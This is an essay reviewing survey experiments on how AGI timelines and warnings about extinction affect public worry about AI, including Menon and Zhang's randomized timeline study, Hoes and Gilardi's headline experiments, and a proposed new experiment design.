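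**Another belief may explain both long timelines and low worry.** The experts in Field's study fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. An expert who thinks of AI as ordinary software may expect it to improve slowly and also expect an off switch to work, without either expectation causing the other.

In the third explanation, the common cause doesn't have to be very strong. In a simple model where a single factor is the only connection between two beliefs, the correlation between the beliefs equals the product of their correlations with the factor. If seeing AI as a tool had a correlation of 0.57 with each belief, the correlation between the beliefs would be 0.57 × 0.57, or about 0.33, which is as large as any that Field found for the statement about distance.

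The Swedish survey is slight evidence that people have a general sense of how fast AI is moving. People who gave an early date for uncontrollable superintelligence also tended to give early dates for medical breakthroughs (a correlation of 0.42) and better living standards (0.53), counting only those who expected the developments to happen at all. People who expect AGI early may therefore be more hopeful as well as more fearful, which would weaken any link between expecting it early and worrying about AI.

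It is less clear what the common cause would be among the public. Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, reports an October 2025 study of 403 Americans. Age, gender, education, politics, income, self-rated knowledge of AI and several other traits together explained only 8% of the variation in concern about AI, and self-rated knowledge did not predict concern at all.

How much people use AI may matter more than when they expect AGI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. If heavy users also expect AGI sooner, they would be a large group who think it is close but aren't especially worried. In a survey that didn't account for AI use, they could hide any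 reduction in worry that comes from thinking AGI is far off.

All three explanations could be partly true, and researchers can't separate them with a survey taken at a single moment. They can test whether distance itself reduces worry with experiments that vary the expected date of AGI, because only then should a new date alone change how worried a person is.

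## Does telling people when AGI will come change how worried they are?

In March 2024 two political scientists, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, gave Americans different dates for the arrival of powerful AI and then measured how worried they were. For the experiment, published as *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,440 people to four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and the fourth read no forecast. Because the assignment was random, any large difference in worry between the groups probably came from what people had read.

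According to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from Menon's university, UC Merced, the texts described expert predictions that AI and robotics could replace many kinds of workers, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. AI that could do all these jobs would be close to AGI. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, rated how worried they were about job loss, and gave their views on several policies.

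Shorter timelines generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs. They also didn't increase support for limiting automation, retraining workers or a universal basic income. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, those people were somewhat more concerned about unemployment from technology than the control group, but no more supportive of these policies.

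UC Merced reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. In the same article, it says shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with this result or with the paper's abstract. The abstract is the better guide because it is Menon and Zhang's own summary.

### What construal level theory predicts

Menon and Zhang based the study on construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed to explain how distance affects thinking. According to the theory, people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. Someone who plans to move house next year thinks about a fresh start and a bigger garden, but the day before the move she thinks about boxes and where she put the keys. Besides being distant in time, an event can be distant because it happens far away, happens to other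 people, or is unlikely.

If a danger feels abstract because it is decades away, a warning with an earlier date should make it feel more concrete and pressing. If this simple reasoning is right, people told that AGI would arrive in 2026 should have worried most, and those told 2060 least.

The results didn't follow that order, and only the most distant date clearly raised worry by itself. Menon and Zhang connect this to other research in which making people feel closer to a risk didn't necessarily increase their support for policies against it.

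This is evidence against the simple application of the theory, but not necessarily against the theory itself. In the theory, unlikely events also feel distant, so a forecast for 2026 can still feel remote to someone who doesn't believe it. But anyone who defends the theory this way has to measure how believable participants found each date, because otherwise the theory could explain any result.

### Was 2060 easier to believe?

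The researchers told UC Merced that the 2060 date may have raised worry because it seemed more credible than a claim that disruption was imminent. In March 2024, people who read the earliest date had to accept that AI could replace teachers and nurses in less than three years. Many may have decided that the experts were exaggerating and ignored the rest.

That is plausible, but in the Sentience Institute's survey, the median American in 2023 already expected AGI within two years. Perhaps people can expect "AGI" soon and still doubt that AI will replace nurses. A participant may also have little reason to worry about her own job in 2060. If she was 40 when she took part, she will be 76 by then and probably retired, though she may worry about her children's jobs.

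There may be nothing to explain, because a significant result for 2060 and insignificant results for the other dates don't show that 2060 worried people more. Suppose these were the shares of people who were worried:

| What they read | Worried (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| No forecast | 50% |
| 2026 | 55% |
| 2030 | 55% |
| 2060 | 57% |

If each group had about 610 people, these figures would produce the pattern that Menon and Zhang found. The seven-point rise for 2060 and the combined rise for all three would be statistically significant, but the five-point rises would not. Yet the two-point gap between 2060 and 2026 could easily be chance.

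For the same reason, the study could have missed a small effect of the date. If 50% of the people who read 2060 were worried, a study of this size would detect a rise to 58% among those who read 2026 about four times in five, but a rise to 53% less than one time in five. The result is therefore good evidence that changing the date in a short text doesn't have a large effect on worry.

### Did people change their expectations?

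Telling people when AGI will come can't have much effect on their worry if they don't believe the date. UC Merced reports that people who read about AI's rapid development predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, but that shorter timelines did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses.

This makes the result harder to interpret. The earliest and latest dates people read were 34 years apart. If people moved their own forecasts a tenth of the way towards the date they read, the groups given those two dates would end up expecting automation only about three and a half years apart. Even if expecting it ten years sooner made another 10% of people worry, the share of people who worried would differ between the groups by about three and a half percentage points, which the experiment would usually miss.

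Menon and Zhang have good evidence that briefly telling the public that powerful AI is near has little effect. They have weaker evidence about what would happen if people became convinced of it. Someone who reads one paragraph about powerful AI arriving in 2026 may not react much, but she could react very differently after her employer replaces half her department with AI.

Support for policies may be particularly hard to change. An earlier paper, Zhang's "No Rage Against the Machines" (2022), also found that the threat of automation did not change people's policy preferences. But in the working paper "Compensate the AI Losers?", Haddad showed videos about AI to 1,002 American white-collar workers and found that they responded far more to AI as a threat to jobs than as a way to be more productive. The workers were already pessimistic about AI's wider effects but slightly optimistic about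 their own incomes. A video about white-collar work may seem more relevant to an office worker than a written forecast about the whole economy.

### Warnings about extinction

Several studies have tested the effect of telling people about the danger itself rather than when it will arrive. The largest, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), included three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read either five news headlines with short introductions or nothing. Some read only about AI as a threat to humanity, some about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits.

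People who read about threats to humanity rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 out of every 100 people moving up by one point. The third experiment also found a rise of 0.31 on a scale from 1 to 10, but this was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance, and about three or four out of 69 would look significant by chance even if none were true.

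The researchers mainly wanted to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after the correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but notes that governments and funders could still be distracted.

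These results show that a few headlines can change what people believe about AI. They don't show directly that people became more worried, because someone can think AI is capable of causing a catastrophe and still trust governments to prevent it. The measure of likelihood also covered only the next ten years, so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2050 could rate one very unlikely in that period and still be frightened of it.

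#### Why did extinction do badly in a message test?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined which warnings would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

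Of the six themes tested, messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk came last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings about extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate such a danger to their own lives. They also think it is hard to get people's attention with long-term threats. But the messages about existential risk differed from those about jobs in many ways, so the test can't show how much the threat's distance in time mattered. Reluctance to think about death probably isn't the whole explanation, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well.

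Also, one of the six themes would rank last even if all of them made people more worried. The poor result for existential risk is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about it change people's beliefs.

Focus groups from the same project may explain why Menon and Zhang's forecasts didn't increase support for new policies. Participants cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone with that attitude could become more worried about automation and still see no reason for a universal basic income.

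### An hour at Harvard

A few headlines are a weak test of whether a serious argument can change people's opinions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured opinions before and after a longer discussion. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke at Harvard in March 2026 for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took questions for another 13.

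About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from broad ranges and the median moved up by only one. Most people (54 of 89) stayed in the same range, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

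People who knew little about the subject changed their minds most:

| Knowledge of the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so their apparent drop means little. But the overall pattern makes sense, since people who have already heard the arguments have less reason to change their views when they hear them again.

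The event is weak evidence about the public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and was already far more worried than most people. There was no control group, and some people may have raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to. One of the two researchers was also the speaker whose influence they were measuring. The survey didn't vary the date of AGI, so it can't show whether urgency contributed to the change.

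### What if the date were for loss of control?

Menon and Zhang studied worry about job loss, and people may react differently to a predicted date for AI escaping human control. Job loss is a familiar problem, and a worker who expects it in 2030 can start to retrain. People can't prepare for extinction in the same way, so an earlier date might alarm them more. It might also alarm them less, if the idea already sounds like science fiction and an early date makes it even harder to believe.

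The answers may also have changed since March 2024, when reasoning models did not yet exist. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* found that 71% of American adults in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Americans may now find a forecast of major job losses within two or three years more believable. But anyone who remembers a forecast of such losses by 2026 may trust the next one less.

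Repeating the experiment would be fairly easy. Researchers could use dates such as 2028, 2032 and 2062, and have some participants read about lost jobs and others about loss of control. They should also ask participants afterwards what date they believe, and repeat the questions a few weeks later. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether people had ignored the date, believed it without worrying, or worried only briefly.

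### The missing experiment

Even a perfect experiment about dates would not test how believing that AGI needs a breakthrough affects people's worry. No published experiment seems to have changed that belief while holding the date fixed.

An experiment to test this would not be hard to design. Some participants would read that experts expect AGI around 2030 and think companies can build it by enlarging and improving today's systems. Others would read that experts expect AGI around the same date but think it will require a major new idea that nobody has had yet. Some real experts hold each view, so the researchers wouldn't have to invent any. News stories about the AAAI survey's 76% would be a poor substitute, because a "dead end" headline implies both that an idea is missing and that AGI is far away.

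Two more groups would read the same texts without a date. This matters because people who learn that an idea is missing will probably assume that AGI is further off. Comparing the versions with and without a date would show how much of any reassurance came from that assumption:

| Why a missing idea might reassure people | Effect on worry without a date | Effect on worry with the same date |
|---|---|---|
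| It makes AGI seem further away | Less worry | No change |
| It is reassuring for some other reason | Less worry | Equally less worry |
| Both | Less worry | A smaller reduction |
| It doesn't reassure them | No change | No change |

The researchers would still have to check that participants believed the date they were given. Someone who reads "2030" and "a major new idea" may decide that 2030 is too early and expect 2050 instead. The two groups would then expect AGI at different times even though they had read the same date. "Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments" (2018), which Zhang wrote with Allan Dafoe and Devin Caughey, discusses the general problem that changing one detail of a story often changes what people assume about the others. Researchers therefore need to ask about those assumptions too.

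Cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle. If about half of people are worried, reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points takes roughly 1,560 people in each group, or 6,200 across all four. Testing whether the reduction in worry is five points larger without a date than with one would take about 12,500 people in total. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly that many, 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, for an experiment on the politics of AI.

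A fifth group could read that AGI needs a new idea, along with Steven Byrnes's argument that the new method might look unimpressive until shortly before it became dangerous. If this group were as worried as the people who read that today's methods are enough, that would suggest that those who read only that AGI needs a new idea were less worried partly because they expected some warning.
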